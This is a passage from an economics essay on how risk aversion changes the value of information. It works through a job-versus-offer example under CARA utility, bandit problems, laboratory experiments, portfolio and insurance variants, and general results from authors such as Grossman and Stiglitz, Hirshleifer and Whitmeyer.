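| 0.05 | 3.26 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.83 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

At its peak, the signal is worth more than five times what it is worth to a risk-neutral worker, compared with two and a half times for perfect information. But the signal's value returns to the risk-neutral benchmark at a γ of about 0.24, half the level for perfect information, and then falls almost to zero. Even after good news, a worker with γ = 0.5 faces a variance of 75 and a risk premium of 18.75. She would keep the job only if her estimate of it rose above 23.75, which has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening.

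Lawrence's test for imperfect information needs only risk-neutral calculations. It compares the spread of a risk-neutral person's default payoff with the spread of her expected payoff after she sees the signal. When the default is a safe job and the signal is about a start-up, the signal can only add spread, so no risk-averse person pays more for the signal than a risk-neutral one, whatever her utility function. The running example fails the test, as it should, because the risk-neutral worker's default there is the risky job.

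The substitution also works for signals about both options, with s² = ρ₁²σ₁² + ρ₂²σ₂², where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the signals' correlations with the job and the offer. If accuracy is equally hard to get for either option, a CARA worker should seek more of it about the more uncertain one, regardless of which she already holds. Zeyu He claims to reverse this familiar advice, arguing that people should study the status quo more closely whenever the status-quo part of option value exceeds the switching part. Suppose the job's standard deviation is 10 and the offer's is 11. The status-quo part is 1.98 and the switching part 1.79, so He's rule favours studying the job, but accuracy about the offer is worth slightly more. In He's baseline, the status quo is ten times as uncertain as the alternative, which is reason enough to study it.

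### Learning by staying

A second departure from the main model is that people often learn about an option by using it. *The Theory of Search* (Kohn and Shavell, 1974) distinguishes inspection, when a person pays to look at something without consuming it, from experience, when she finds out by consuming it. A shopper can inspect a refrigerator, but she has to eat a restaurant's food to judge it, so learning sometimes means eating a bad meal.

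The running example can show how much this matters to a cautious person. Suppose the job's total worth X arrives evenly over ten years, one year in the job reveals it, and the other employer will still take her for the remaining nine on the same terms. A worker who tries the job for a year ends up with

X/10 + 0.9 max(X, m) = max(X, m) − 0.1 max(m − X, 0).

She gets what a free inspection would give her, minus a tenth of the shortfall if the job is worse than the offer. Learning this way loses her only 0.20 on average, but she loses nothing if the job turns out well and most if it turns out terribly, which adds risk.

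| γ | Value of a free inspection | Value of a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| 0.05 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 4.83 | 4.49 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.47 |

The trial's value still peaks at γ = 0.1, so the insurance effect is still present. A free inspection is always worth something, but a worker with γ above about 1.3 would rather leave today than risk one more year. The inspection's advantage over the trial also grows with γ. If an inspection costs 0.3, workers with γ of 0 or 0.05 prefer the trial, while those with γ of 0.1 or more prefer to pay for the inspection.

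### Searching with a sure thing in hand

Kohn and Shavell mainly study a person who draws one offer after another and can always go back to the best so far. They prove that she keeps searching while her best offer is worth less than a certain amount, called the switchpoint, and stops once it is worth more. They also prove, in their sixteenth theorem, that the more risk-averse of two searchers has the lower switchpoint and therefore searches less.

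This is because the searcher, like the worker whose default is safe, chooses at each step between a certain payoff from stopping and a gamble from continuing. So if the more risk-averse person is willing to continue, the less risk-averse one is too.

Under CARA, we can calculate how much risk aversion lowers the switchpoint and shortens the search. Suppose offers come from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, each costs 1 to obtain, and there is no discounting. Then the switchpoint r solves CE[max(Y − r, 0)] = 1, where Y is the next offer. The left side is the value of information to someone who would leave, with r in place of m. A risk-neutral searcher accepts the first offer of at least 19.0 and sees 5.5 offers on average. These figures fall to 17.9 and 4.7 with γ = 0.05, to 15.1 and 3.3 with γ = 0.2, and to 10.8 and 2.1 with γ = 0.5. *Expected utility maximizing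 job search* (Hall, Lippman and McCall, 1979) studies job search by someone who maximises expected utility.

Kohn and Shavell also have a result closer to the insurance effect. Someone who is unsure of the distribution of offers has a switchpoint at least as high as someone who makes the same forecast of the next offer but is certain of the distribution. The unsure searcher also learns about the market from each draw. Good news encourages her to continue, and bad news does her little harm because she can go back to an earlier offer. The result no longer holds if she cannot go back.

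In their model, more uncertainty about each offer can encourage or discourage search. With inspection, a wider spread with the same mean can make a good offer more likely without making a bad one more harmful, so even a risk-averse person may prefer to search among riskier offers. In the experience case, the same spread makes each trial less pleasant for her, and she may give up sooner.

Kohn and Shavell add up utility period by period, which complicates comparisons with the CARA worker because a more concave utility function also strengthens the searcher's preference for an even stream of payments. QuantEcon's *Job Search V*, a lecture on search with risk-sensitive preferences, warns that a concave utility function for each period does not isolate the caution that makes someone accept a moderate offer now over the chance of a better one later. The CARA worker has no separate preference for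 even payments because she applies the utility function once, to the total.

### Bandits

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a person chooses repeatedly among options and learns an option's payoffs only by choosing it. The version closest to the worker's problem has one safe option and one uncertain option. *Risk Aversion, Road Choice, and the One-Armed Bandit Problem* (Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma, 2007) applies it to a driver who chooses each day between a safe road and a road with a random travel time. The paper compares four drivers, from the best informed, who knows the random road's travel time in advance, to the least informed, who learns about it only by taking that road.

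In a later paper, the same three researchers concluded that a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose the safe option. Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, found an exception. In their model a safe option makes payments of size b, once per unit of time on average. The uncertain option is either bad, in which case it never pays, or good, in which case it makes payments of size h at an average rate λ. A person keeps trying it until her probability that it is good falls below a threshold. Their threshold can be written as

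r / [r + (r + λ)(G − 1)], with G = λu(h)/u(b),

where r is the discount rate and u(0) = 0. It depends on risk aversion only through G, the value of a good uncertain option relative to the safe one. If h is larger than b, a more concave utility function lowers G, and the more risk-averse person gives up sooner. If h is smaller than b, G rises, and she persists longer.

With b = 10 and r = 0.1, if a good option pays 20 once per period, the threshold is 8 per cent for a risk-neutral person and 40 per cent for a risk-averse person with utility 1 − exp(−0.2x). If a good option instead pays 5 three times per period, the thresholds are 6 per cent and under 3 per cent, so the risk-averse person explores more than the risk-neutral one.

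Novák and Willems explain this by saying that trying the uncertain option produces information, which reduces the risk she will face later. The published version, *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (Keller, Novák and Willems, 2019), gives the same explanation. But the reversal does not require learning. Someone who ignored the future would choose the uncertain option when its probability of being good exceeded 1/G, and this threshold is also lower for the more risk-averse person when h is below b. In the example it is 67 per cent for the risk-neutral person and 46 per cent for the cautious one. The uncertain option attracts the cautious person because, if good, it pays small amounts often, which she prefers to large amounts paid rarely. The worker's insurance effect comes from a desire to insure a lifetime total, and this model gives her no reason to do that because it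 adds up utilities over time.

An economist who sees someone persist with an uncertain option still cannot conclude that the person likes risk. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) makes the related point that if some belief and pattern of learning can explain any given sequence of choices by one person, some belief and pattern of learning can also explain the same choices by anyone more risk-averse. An observer can therefore rule out fewer explanations of a cautious person's behaviour.

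Exponential utility of the total payoff makes bandit problems easier to solve. In the classic solution for a risk-neutral person with discounting, each option has an index that depends only on its own history, and she plays the option with the highest index. Denardo, Park and Rothblum extended this approach to exponential utility in *Risk-Sensitive and Risk-Neutral Multiarmed Bandits* (2007). They assign each option two numbers in each state, a utility and a factor that multiplies the utility of whatever comes next, and show that she should play any option that no other dominates. The factor plays the same role as the worker's savings. Their result shows how a person with a given γ should explore, but not whether she explores more than someone with a lower γ.

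### What people do in experiments

Subjects in laboratory experiments tend to explore too little. In Hudja and Woods (2024), *Exploration versus exploitation*, subjects played a bandit of the kind that Novák and Willems analyse. They responded in the predicted direction to changes in the prior probability, the safe payment and the discount factor, but responded too weakly to the first two and typically gave up too soon. In a 2020 working paper on the experiment, summarised in Woods's *List of Experimental Economics Papers*, a structural estimate supported risk aversion as one possible cause, along with slow updating of beliefs and distorted probabilities. The published version no longer treats risk aversion as a sufficient explanation. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, found that the strategies that best fit most subjects were biased towards repeating the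 last choice, a habit that a risk-aversion coefficient does not describe.

People also buy too little information when they can pay for it directly. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators bought an average of 2.3 signals about each candidate. When they stopped, one more signal was worth over 50 cents in about half of cases and over a dollar in a third. These figures assume risk neutrality, but typical levels of risk aversion would not have changed the conclusion.

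*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports an experiment on students' willingness to pay for information about schools. Students bought less information than theory predicts under all three rules for how much they knew about their priority (p = 0.043, p = 0.066 and p < 0.01). Risk aversion could explain this, since it reduces the incentive to buy information in that setting, and the paper includes a further experiment partly to account for it. It also measures curiosity as the amount students would pay for information when they had no chance of admission. Expected-utility theory predicts that they would pay nothing, because the information could not change the outcome.

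Few experiments measure risk aversion separately from exploration. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), subjects first made choices about an urn with ten green and ten red balls, which measured their risk aversion. They then played a forecasting game in which turning over more cards made each forecast safer but left time for fewer forecasts. More evidence always reduced risk, so the game could test only one side of the theory. *Chimpanzees adapt their exploration to key properties of the environment* similarly compares how many trays each chimpanzee opened, about half on average, with its risk preferences from an earlier study and with its caretakers' ratings.

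Wang and Yang (2026) registered an online experiment, *Risk Aversion and Costly Information Acquisition*, with about 210 people in three groups of 70. One group faces higher stakes than the baseline, and another faces a more complex problem. Varying the stakes is useful because under CARA, doubling every payoff has the same effect on the ratio of a signal's value to the stakes as doubling γ. The registration, last updated the day before the experiment was due to start in May 2026, contains no results.

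None of these experiments varies whether the default is the risky option or the safe one, though the design in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* could easily do so. Participants choose between a path that always yields 6 apples and one that yields between 0 and 12, and can give up an apple to learn which of two contexts applies to the uncertain path. The uncertain path stays the same throughout, and the information is partial because the context changes the odds but does not determine the outcome.

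An experimenter could separate the insurance effect from curiosity, carelessness and habit by running two versions of such a task, one with the payoffs of the running example and the other with those of the safe job and the uncertain start-up. A risk-neutral participant would pay the same in both. For perfect information, a participant with γ = 0.05 would pay 3.26 in the first version and 1.62 in the second. For a signal with ρ = 0.5, the same participant would pay 1.08 and 0.18. Because this difference is sixfold, a noisy signal would make the insurance effect easier to detect.

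## What if the risk can be scaled, hedged or insured?

So far, the person in the model could reduce her risk only by giving up the whole status quo. A job is close to an all-or-nothing choice like this, but an owner can usually sell part of a shareholding or a company, and insurers will take over some risks completely. Selling part or insuring protects a cautious person even if she learns nothing about the status quo, so these options change what the information is worth to her.

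### Keeping part of the status quo

Consider a founder whose stake in a company has an uncertain value X, with the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of 10 as the worker's job. An investor offers 5 for the whole stake, or the same rate for any fraction of it. If she keeps a share a, she ends up with

aX + (1 − a)m = m + a(X − m).

This is normal with mean m + aΔ and standard deviation aσ, so its certainty equivalent is

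m + aΔ − γa²σ²/2.

The derivative with respect to a is Δ − γaσ², which is zero at a = Δ/(γσ²). She cannot keep more than the whole stake, so the best share without information is min(1, Δ/(γσ²)).

In the example, the founder keeps a share 0.05/γ of her stake, up to a maximum of one. She keeps everything if γ is 0.05 or less, half if γ is 0.1, and a quarter if γ is 0.2. She sells part of it once γ exceeds half the indifference level γ*. However cautious she is, she never sells the whole stake, because a very small holding raises her mean payoff and adds almost no risk.

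Once she knows X exactly, she has no use for partial sales, because she sells everything if X is below 5 and keeps everything if it is above. Exploring therefore still gives her max(X, m), and the information loses value only because she can now do better without it. At γ = 0.1, keeping half the stake is worth 5 + 2.5 − 1.25 = 6.25 to her, while keeping all or none of it is worth 5. Exploring is worth 9.83, so the value of information is 9.83 − 6.25 = 3.58, compared with 4.83 when she must keep all or nothing.

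| γ | Share kept without information | Value of information, any share | Value of information, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 0.08 | 0.625 | 3.61 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.58 | 4.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.94 | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.92 |

The value still rises and then falls, but it peaks lower and earlier, at about 3.61 when γ is about 0.084. Above γ = 0.05, the founder sells more of her stake as she becomes more cautious, so extra risk aversion lowers the value of her default by less. The value returns to the risk-neutral benchmark at a γ of about 0.40, compared with 0.48 before.

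### Investors who can hold any amount

An investor in a traded share can borrow to buy more of it, or sell it short by selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Let m be the price of one unit and X its later payoff, and ignore interest. Her holding a can then be any number, positive or negative, so she chooses a = Δ/(γσ²). This raises her certainty equivalent by Δ²/(2γσ²) compared with holding nothing.

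Suppose she can first buy a signal that reduces the variance of X from σ² to v. After hearing it she has a new estimate of the gap, d, and she holds d/(γv) units, which gives her a gain of d²/(2γv). Before she hears the signal, d is normal with mean Δ and variance σ² − v. Her expected utility therefore depends on the mean of exp(−d²/2v). Completing the square, as in the earlier derivations, gives

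E[exp(−d²/2v)] = √(v/σ²) × exp(−Δ²/2σ²).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −γ turns this into a gain of Δ²/(2γσ²) + (1/2γ) ln(σ²/v). The first term is what she would have gained without the signal, so the signal is worth

V = (1/2γ) ln(σ²/v).

The gap does not appear in this formula, and the uncertainty matters only through the ratio of the two variances. A signal with a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance, so it is worth 0.144/γ for any asset. The table compares this with the signal's value to people in the running example who can hold at most one unit of the asset.

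| γ | All or nothing | Any share from 0 to 1 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 2.88 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The value falls at every step in the last column, but the middle column still peaks at about 1.28 near γ = 0.07. Being able to hold part of the asset nearly halves the signal's value at γ = 0.1, where the all-or-nothing choice is hardest. At γ = 0.5 it raises the signal's value, because an all-or-nothing chooser that cautious almost never hears news good enough to keep the whole stake, while a founder who can keep part of it can respond to good news by keeping a little more.

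The risk-neutral case gives no finite benchmark here, because an investor's best holding and the value of information about which way to bet both grow without limit as γ approaches zero. Perfect information has infinite value even to a risk-averse investor, because v is then zero and she can make a riskless profit of any size. Both results assume that she can trade any amount without moving the price. The economist Muendler points out that in equilibrium a risk-neutral investor expects the same return from a risky stock as from a safe bond, and so expects to gain nothing from information.

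The formula is implicit in a well-known model of financial markets. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, studied traders with CARA utility who either pay c for a signal about an asset's return or see only its market price. They proved that an informed trader's expected utility, divided by an uninformed trader's, equals

exp(γc) × √(variance given the signal / variance given the price).

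Both utilities are negative, so a ratio below one means the informed trader is better off. The highest acceptable fee makes the ratio equal to one. Solving for c gives the formula above, with the variance given the price in place of σ².

This replacement matters because prices reveal part of what informed traders know. Suppose that watching the price already reduces the variance from 100 to 85. For a trader with γ = 0.1, a signal that reduces it further to 75 is then worth 0.63, less than half its value to someone who learns nothing from the price. If prices revealed the whole signal, nobody would pay for it, and there would be no information for prices to reveal. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot fully reflect costly information.

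In Liang and Ye (2024), *Optimal Information Acquisition for Eliminating Estimation Risk*, the investor trades a share continuously up to a fixed date without knowing its average return. She learns from the share's price and can also acquire extra information. Under CARA utility, the value of the extra information is again inversely proportional to γ.

Even complete knowledge of the average return has only finite value, since the price continues to fluctuate around it. Liang and Ye derive an upper bound of (1/2γ) ln(1 + T/t₀), where T is the time left to invest and t₀ is the length of price history that would have taught the investor what she knew at the start. With their illustrative figures of T = 2, t₀ = 4 and γ = 0.001, the bound is 203. She would gain 36 of this by watching the price for free, so the extra information is worth at most 167. They find that she should gather information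 early, when she has more time to use it.

### An index for pieces of information

Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, derived a single ranking of pieces of information for a class of investors. In their model, no available investment has a positive expected return until news arrives, so uninformed investors keep their money safe. Every investor in the class also regards losing everything as infinitely bad. Under these assumptions, the ranking depends only on how much the information reduces the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of an investor's beliefs. The investor who would pay most for information has logarithmic utility and is the least risk-averse member of the class.

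CARA investors are not in this class, because their utility from losing everything is finite, but entropy appears in their case too. The entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the formula (1/2γ) ln(σ²/v) is the reduction in entropy divided by γ.

In a later paper, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, the three economists gave each combination of information and price an index. The index is the risk aversion of the CARA investor who is just willing to buy. If the price is k, the formula is

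index = −(1/k) ln Σ p(s) exp(−D(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible signals and p(s) is the probability of signal s. D(s) is the relative entropy from the investor's initial beliefs to her beliefs after the signal, which measures how far the signal has moved them. It equals the sum of p ln(p/q) over the possible states of the world, where p is the initial probability of a state and q its probability after the signal.

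CARA investors buy the information if their γ is no higher than the index, and refuse it otherwise. Investors without CARA utility also buy if their absolute risk aversion is below the index at all levels of wealth, and refuse if it is always above. The decision can depend on wealth only for people whose risk aversion is above the index at some levels of wealth and below it at others. Halving the price doubles the index, so people twice as risk-averse as the previous marginal buyer become willing to pay.

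One of the paper's examples concerns a forecast of whether there will be a recession, when both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If the forecast is right with probability β, a CARA investor would pay

−(1/γ) ln(2√(β(1 − β))).

With β = 0.75 this is 0.144/γ, the same as for the normal signal with ρ = 0.5. The two values match exactly because a forecast that is right three quarters of the time has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and both formulas reduce to −(1/2γ) ln(1 − ρ²).

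Cabrales and colleagues use survey evidence on risk attitudes and household wealth to suggest a realistic range for absolute risk aversion of about 0.0000018 to 0.0005 per dollar, or a γ between 0.0018 and 0.5 when money is measured in thousands of dollars. The 75 per cent forecast is worth about $290 at the most risk-averse end of this range and about $80,000 at the least risk-averse end. They note that an Australian regulator told consumers to expect to pay $200 to $700 for simple financial advice and $2,000 to $4,000 for more comprehensive advice, and that these amounts fall within such ranges.

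That comparison is loose because the model's prices depend on very large bets. To get $80,000 of value from the forecast, the least cautious investor would have to bet about $305,000 at even odds on whether there will be a recession. The most cautious would bet about $1,100. Unlimited betting also explains why, in the paper, a signal can have an infinite index without ever revealing the true state. The signal only has to rule out at least one state every time, because an investor can then bet as much as she likes against a state she knows will not occur.

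### Why more cautious investors pay less

Cabrales and colleagues prove that one investor buys information whenever another does, whatever their wealth levels, if and only if the first is uniformly less risk-averse. This means that the first investor's highest absolute risk aversion is no greater than the second's lowest. The "if" direction follows as it did for Kohn and Shavell's searchers, because buying information exchanges sure wealth for a gamble, and anyone less risk-averse than a willing buyer would accept that gamble too.

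This reasoning requires a riskless default, which the model guarantees because no investment is attractive without news. The investors are therefore in the same position as the worker with the safe job and the unattractive start-up. The theorem does not conflict with the insurance effect, because that effect arises when the default is risky.

The unlimited investor with normal returns needs a different explanation, since she usually holds some of the risky asset by default. Her holding is Δ/(γσ²), so her risk premium is Δ²/(2γσ²). If her risk aversion doubles, she halves her holding, which cuts her variance to a quarter and her risk premium to half. The worker's premium on an indivisible job is γσ²/2, which doubles when γ does. The insurance effect grows with her risk aversion because she cannot reduce the risk she bears. The founder is in the worker's position as long as γ is below 0.05,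 because she would hold more than the whole stake if she could. Above that level she begins to behave like the investor.

According to Kihlstrom's survey, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors*, a similar intuition goes back to unpublished 1985 work by Losq and Sobti on CARA investors. The intuition is that more risk-averse people choose more conservative investments, so they have less use for information about returns.

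Cabrales and colleagues themselves give an example in which the relationship reverses. A CARA investor can put exactly $1 into an asset that pays $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and for $0.50 she can learn the outcome first. She invests without the information if her risk aversion is below about 0.23 per dollar, buys the information if it is between 0.23 and 4.6, and does neither if it is higher. The information is worth 10 cents to a risk-neutral investor, because it saves her $1 in a tenth of cases. Its value peaks at about $1 when risk aversion is near 2.3. This is the same pattern as the worker's, with a favourable gamble of fixed size as the default.

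If the investor could put in any part of the dollar, she would reduce her stake once her risk aversion passed 0.44. She would stop buying the information at a risk aversion of about 1.1 instead of 4.6. At 2.3, the information would be worth about 24 cents to her instead of $1. Cabrales and colleagues likewise say that more risk-averse people may pay more for expert advice that helps them avoid large losses if the market does not offer suitable assets for hedging.

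### Insurance at a fair price

The founder had to accept half the mean value for the part of her stake that she sold. Suppose instead that an insurer offers the worker a fair contract on the value of her job, X. It pays her 10 − X when the job is worth less than 10, and she pays the insurer X − 10 when it is worth more. The contract costs nothing on average and guarantees her 10 if she stays, so every risk-averse worker would sign it and then value her default at 10, whatever her γ.

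The value of the information now depends on the terms of the contract. If the contract ends when she leaves the job, she will never leave, because staying guarantees her 10 and the offer is only 5. Learning X is then worth nothing, even to a risk-neutral worker who has signed.

If the contract continues after she leaves, information can still help her. When she learns that X is below 5, she can take the offer and still collect 10 − X from the insurer. She ends up with 10 + max(5 − X, 0), a sure 10 plus the put option from exploring. She no longer has bad outcomes for the put to offset, so she values it as the stranger did, at 1.62 for γ = 0.05 and 1.36 for γ = 0.1. Without the insurance effect, the put is a gamble that is worth less to her the more risk-averse she is.

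If fair insurance also covered the uncertain payoff from exploring, the worker could exchange max(X, m) for its mean of 11.98. Every worker, however risk averse, would then value the information at 11.98 − 10 = 1.98, as a risk-neutral worker does.

So far the worker has insured before learning X. If X becomes public first, she can no longer insure, because no insurer will pay 10 for a job that everyone knows is worth 3. She is left with the gamble max(X, 5). At γ = 0.1 that gamble is worth 9.83 to her, less than the 10 she would have had with full insurance and no news. At γ = 0.05 it is worth 10.76, so she still gains from learning X. The table gives the value of learning X in each case, compared with being fully insured and learning nothing.

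| γ | News after she insures | Public news before she can insure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | −0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | −1.43 |

News can do harm by destroying insurance, which cannot happen in the main model because nobody offers any there. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, identified this harm in markets where people trade claims on an uncertain future. Risk-averse people can use such trades to share their risks, but only while they do not know what will happen. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of them would pay an informed outsider to say nothing until they had traded. News that arrives after they have traded does not harm them in this way.

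Hirshleifer's main numerical example shows how much the private and social value of information can differ. Everyone holds the same amount of corn now and will receive 200 units next period with probability 0.6, or 80 units with probability 0.4. Someone who secretly learns which will happen can sell uninformed people claims that are about to become worthless. The trade raises that person's expected utility by as much as a 40 per cent increase in consumption in both periods would. If everybody learns the news at once, prices adjust but nobody's consumption changes, so the community should pay nothing for it.

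People who can only trade their corn have no useful way to respond to public news. When they can also change what they produce, Hirshleifer says, the gain from better decisions must be weighed against the added risk. The other employer's offer makes such a gain possible for the worker. Without the offer, learning the job's value before she could insure it would cost her the whole risk premium on the job, which is 2.5 at γ = 0.05 and 5 at γ = 0.1. With the offer, the gain from being able to leave a bad job exceeds the loss of insurance if γ is below about 0.09. A more risk-averse worker would pay to keep the value of her job secret until she had insured it.

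## How far does the result hold beyond CARA utility?

CARA utility keeps the calculations short, but many people probably become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer, so it matters which results depend on CARA. The rise and fall in the value of perfect information does not depend on CARA, but measuring that value independently of wealth requires it.

### Why there is no general rule

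According to Lawrence, the value of information has no general monotonic relationship with risk aversion, wealth, the amount of statistical information a signal carries, or the variability of a person's prior beliefs. *The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981) draws together such results and concludes that properties of the decision and of the person do not affect the value of information in a consistent direction, but some properties of the information source do. For example, adding pure noise to a signal never makes it more valuable to anyone.

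The running example is enough to prove that risk aversion and the value of learning have no general relationship, because the value rises as γ increases to 0.1 and then falls.

The result on prior uncertainty comes from *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information* (Gould, 1974). Suppose the offer pays 5 and the job pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The job has the same mean as the offer, so a risk-averse worker leaves by default. If she explores, she gets 5 or 10 with equal probability. Replacing the 10 with an even chance of 5 or 15 makes the job more uncertain without changing its mean. Exploring then gives her 5 with probability 0.75 and 15 with probability 0.25. Her mean payoff from exploring is still 7.5, but the gamble is riskier, so every risk-averse worker would pay less for the information. For instance, a worker with savings of 10 and logarithmic utility would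 pay 2.29 before the change and 1.99 after.

A risk-neutral worker would pay 2.5 in both cases. With one known option and one uncertain one, a mean-preserving spread cannot lower the value of perfect information to her, because max(x, m) is convex in x. Such a spread can lower the value to a risk-averse worker because she also cares how the payoff from exploring is spread out.

Later work looked for conditions that restore a relationship between risk aversion and the value of information. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information*, Willinger (1989) showed that a "local" property determines how the expected value of information varies with an index of risk aversion, and used it to study a simple portfolio choice and to discuss earlier results by Freixas and Kihlstrom. Under CARA, a small increase in risk aversion from a given γ raises the value of information if it lowers the certainty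 equivalent of the default more than that of exploring.

### Every prior and every signal

*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a much stricter standard. One decision problem makes information more valuable than another only if every signal is worth at least as much in the first, whatever the person's prior beliefs.

To see what this requires, suppose the job is worth 20 with probability q and 0 otherwise, while the offer still pays 5. A worker's value function gives the highest expected utility she can reach at each q. It is flat at low q, where she takes the offer, and rises in a straight line once q is high enough for her to stay. The bend, where she switches, is at q = 0.25 for a risk-neutral worker, since the job's mean is then 5, and at about 0.455 for a worker with γ = 0.1.

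A signal replaces one belief with a spread of possible beliefs that have the same average. It has value only if the spread crosses the bend in her value function, because otherwise she makes the same choice whatever she learns. The signal's value is the average of the value function over the new beliefs, minus its level at the old one. The difference between two people's values for the same signal is therefore the same calculation applied to the difference between their value functions. Whitmeyer's central theorem, which follows from Jensen's inequality, is that one person values every signal at least as much as the other, at every prior, exactly when the first person's value function minus the second's is convex.

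A change in risk aversion fails the test because it moves the bend. Suppose q is 0.25 and a signal will move it to 0.2 or 0.3 with equal probability. A risk-neutral worker would pay 0.5 for the signal, but a worker with γ = 0.1 would pay nothing, since she takes the offer either way. If q is instead 0.455 and the signal will move it by 0.05 in either direction, the risk-neutral worker would pay nothing and the risk-averse worker about 0.36. So neither worker values information more than the other in Whitmeyer's sense.

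With several actions to choose from, a person who becomes more or less risk-averse might by coincidence still switch actions at all the same beliefs as before. Whitmeyer proves that for any finite set of actions, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs would eliminate this coincidence.

### Fixing the prior

The insurance effect is a narrower claim. It compares people who all keep the job given their actual beliefs, and it concerns a signal that reveals the job's value.

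Whitmeyer also gives a test for a single prior. Any information is worth more in one problem than in another if, after adding a suitable linear function, the first value function equals the second at that prior and is nowhere below it. We can apply this to the two-outcome job by setting everyone's utility to 0 for a payoff of 0 and to 1 for a payoff of 20. The expected utility of staying is then q for everyone, and the utility of the offer equals the belief at which the person switches. This belief is 0.25 for a risk-neutral worker, 0.35 with γ = 0.05 and 0.455 with γ = 0.1. On this scale, becoming more risk-averse has the same effect as receiving a better offer.

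If the prior is 0.5, all three of these workers stay by default. Their value functions are equal at that prior, and the more cautious worker's function is never lower, so she gains more utility from every signal, not only from perfect information. A worker with γ = 0.2 switches at 0.644, so she leaves by default. Any further increase in risk aversion lowers her utility gain from every signal.

This comparison depends on how utility is scaled. Whitmeyer proves that multiplying a person's utility by any number above one raises the value of all information without changing her choices. Fixing utility at 0 and 1 is convenient but arbitrary, so comparing people still requires putting a price on information in money, and the result then no longer holds for every signal.

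Suppose the job is worth 20 with probability 0.9, and a signal detects half of the bad jobs and gives no false alarms. Workers with γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 both stay by default. The more cautious worker gains more utility from the signal but would pay only 1.41 for it, while the other would pay 1.58. The signal can miss a bad job, in which case the fee makes her worst outcome worse, as it did with the adviser's news about the project.

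### When the cost is not money

Whitmeyer's model of people who choose their own information subtracts the cost of learning directly from expected utility. This suits costs such as effort or boredom better than a fee, and the form of the cost matters even under CARA.

Savings multiply a CARA worker's utility by a constant, so they do not affect the fee she would pay. But if her savings fall by 10 and γ is 0.05, her utility gain from exploring is multiplied by e^0.5, or about 1.65, while the effort is no more unpleasant than before. The poorer worker therefore explores in some cases where the richer one would not.

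An independent risk has a similar effect. If her husband's income has a standard deviation of 10 around an unchanged mean, her utility gain from exploring rises by about 13 per cent, but the highest fee she would pay stays the same. Which worker explores more can therefore depend on whether exploring takes money or effort.

### Buying and selling prices

The value of information in the earlier sections is a buying price. The selling price is the smallest payment the decision maker would accept to give up information she could have had for free. Under CARA, both prices equal the gain in certainty equivalent.

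Logarithmic utility is one example outside CARA. A worker with savings w who receives x has utility ln(w + x), so her absolute risk aversion, 1/(w + x), falls as she becomes richer. The job pays 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the offer pays 5.

With savings of 10, her wealth ends up at 10 or 30 if she stays, which she values at √(10 × 30) = 17.32. If she explores for free, she ends up with 15 or 30, which she values at 21.21. Her certainty equivalent rises by 3.89. To find the buying price p, set

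(15 − p)(30 − p) = 10 × 30,

which gives p = 3.63. The selling price s solves

(10 + s)(30 + s) = 15 × 30,

which gives s = 3.45. She would pay more for the information than she would accept to give it up. Paying the fee makes her poorer and more cautious, which makes the protection from exploring more useful to her, and receiving the payment has the opposite effect.

| Savings | Default | Buying price | Selling price |
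|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave | 3.90 | 4.03 |
| 2 | Leave | 4.24 | 3.94 |
| 2.5 | Indifferent | 4.39 | 3.89 |
| 5 | Stay | 4.04 | 3.71 |
| 10 | Stay | 3.63 | 3.45 |
| 50 | Stay | 2.87 | 2.85 |

Both prices approach the risk-neutral value of 2.5 as savings grow, because a person with logarithmic utility is nearly risk-neutral about a gamble that is small relative to their savings.

The two prices can also rank information sources differently. Bakır and Klutke (2011), in *Information and preference reversals in lotteries*, give an example with initial wealth of $130 and two pieces of information about the same gamble. The person would pay $2.95 for the piece that raises utility more and $2.98 for the other. The reversal occurs because paying the fee changes the person's attitude to the remaining risks. The selling price always ranks information by the gain in utility, so it would be higher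 for the first piece. However, the person in the example likes risk, and the two buying prices are close, as they are in many of Bakır and Klutke's other examples of reversals.

Hazen and Sounderpandian claimed that buying and selling prices rank information alike only if utility is linear or exponential. *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information* (Hazen 2025) corrects this. The claim is true if the rankings must agree in every decision that a person with that utility function might face. In a single decision, the rankings may also agree for other utility functions, for instance if each information source is a more detailed version of the last, because both prices then rise with the detail.

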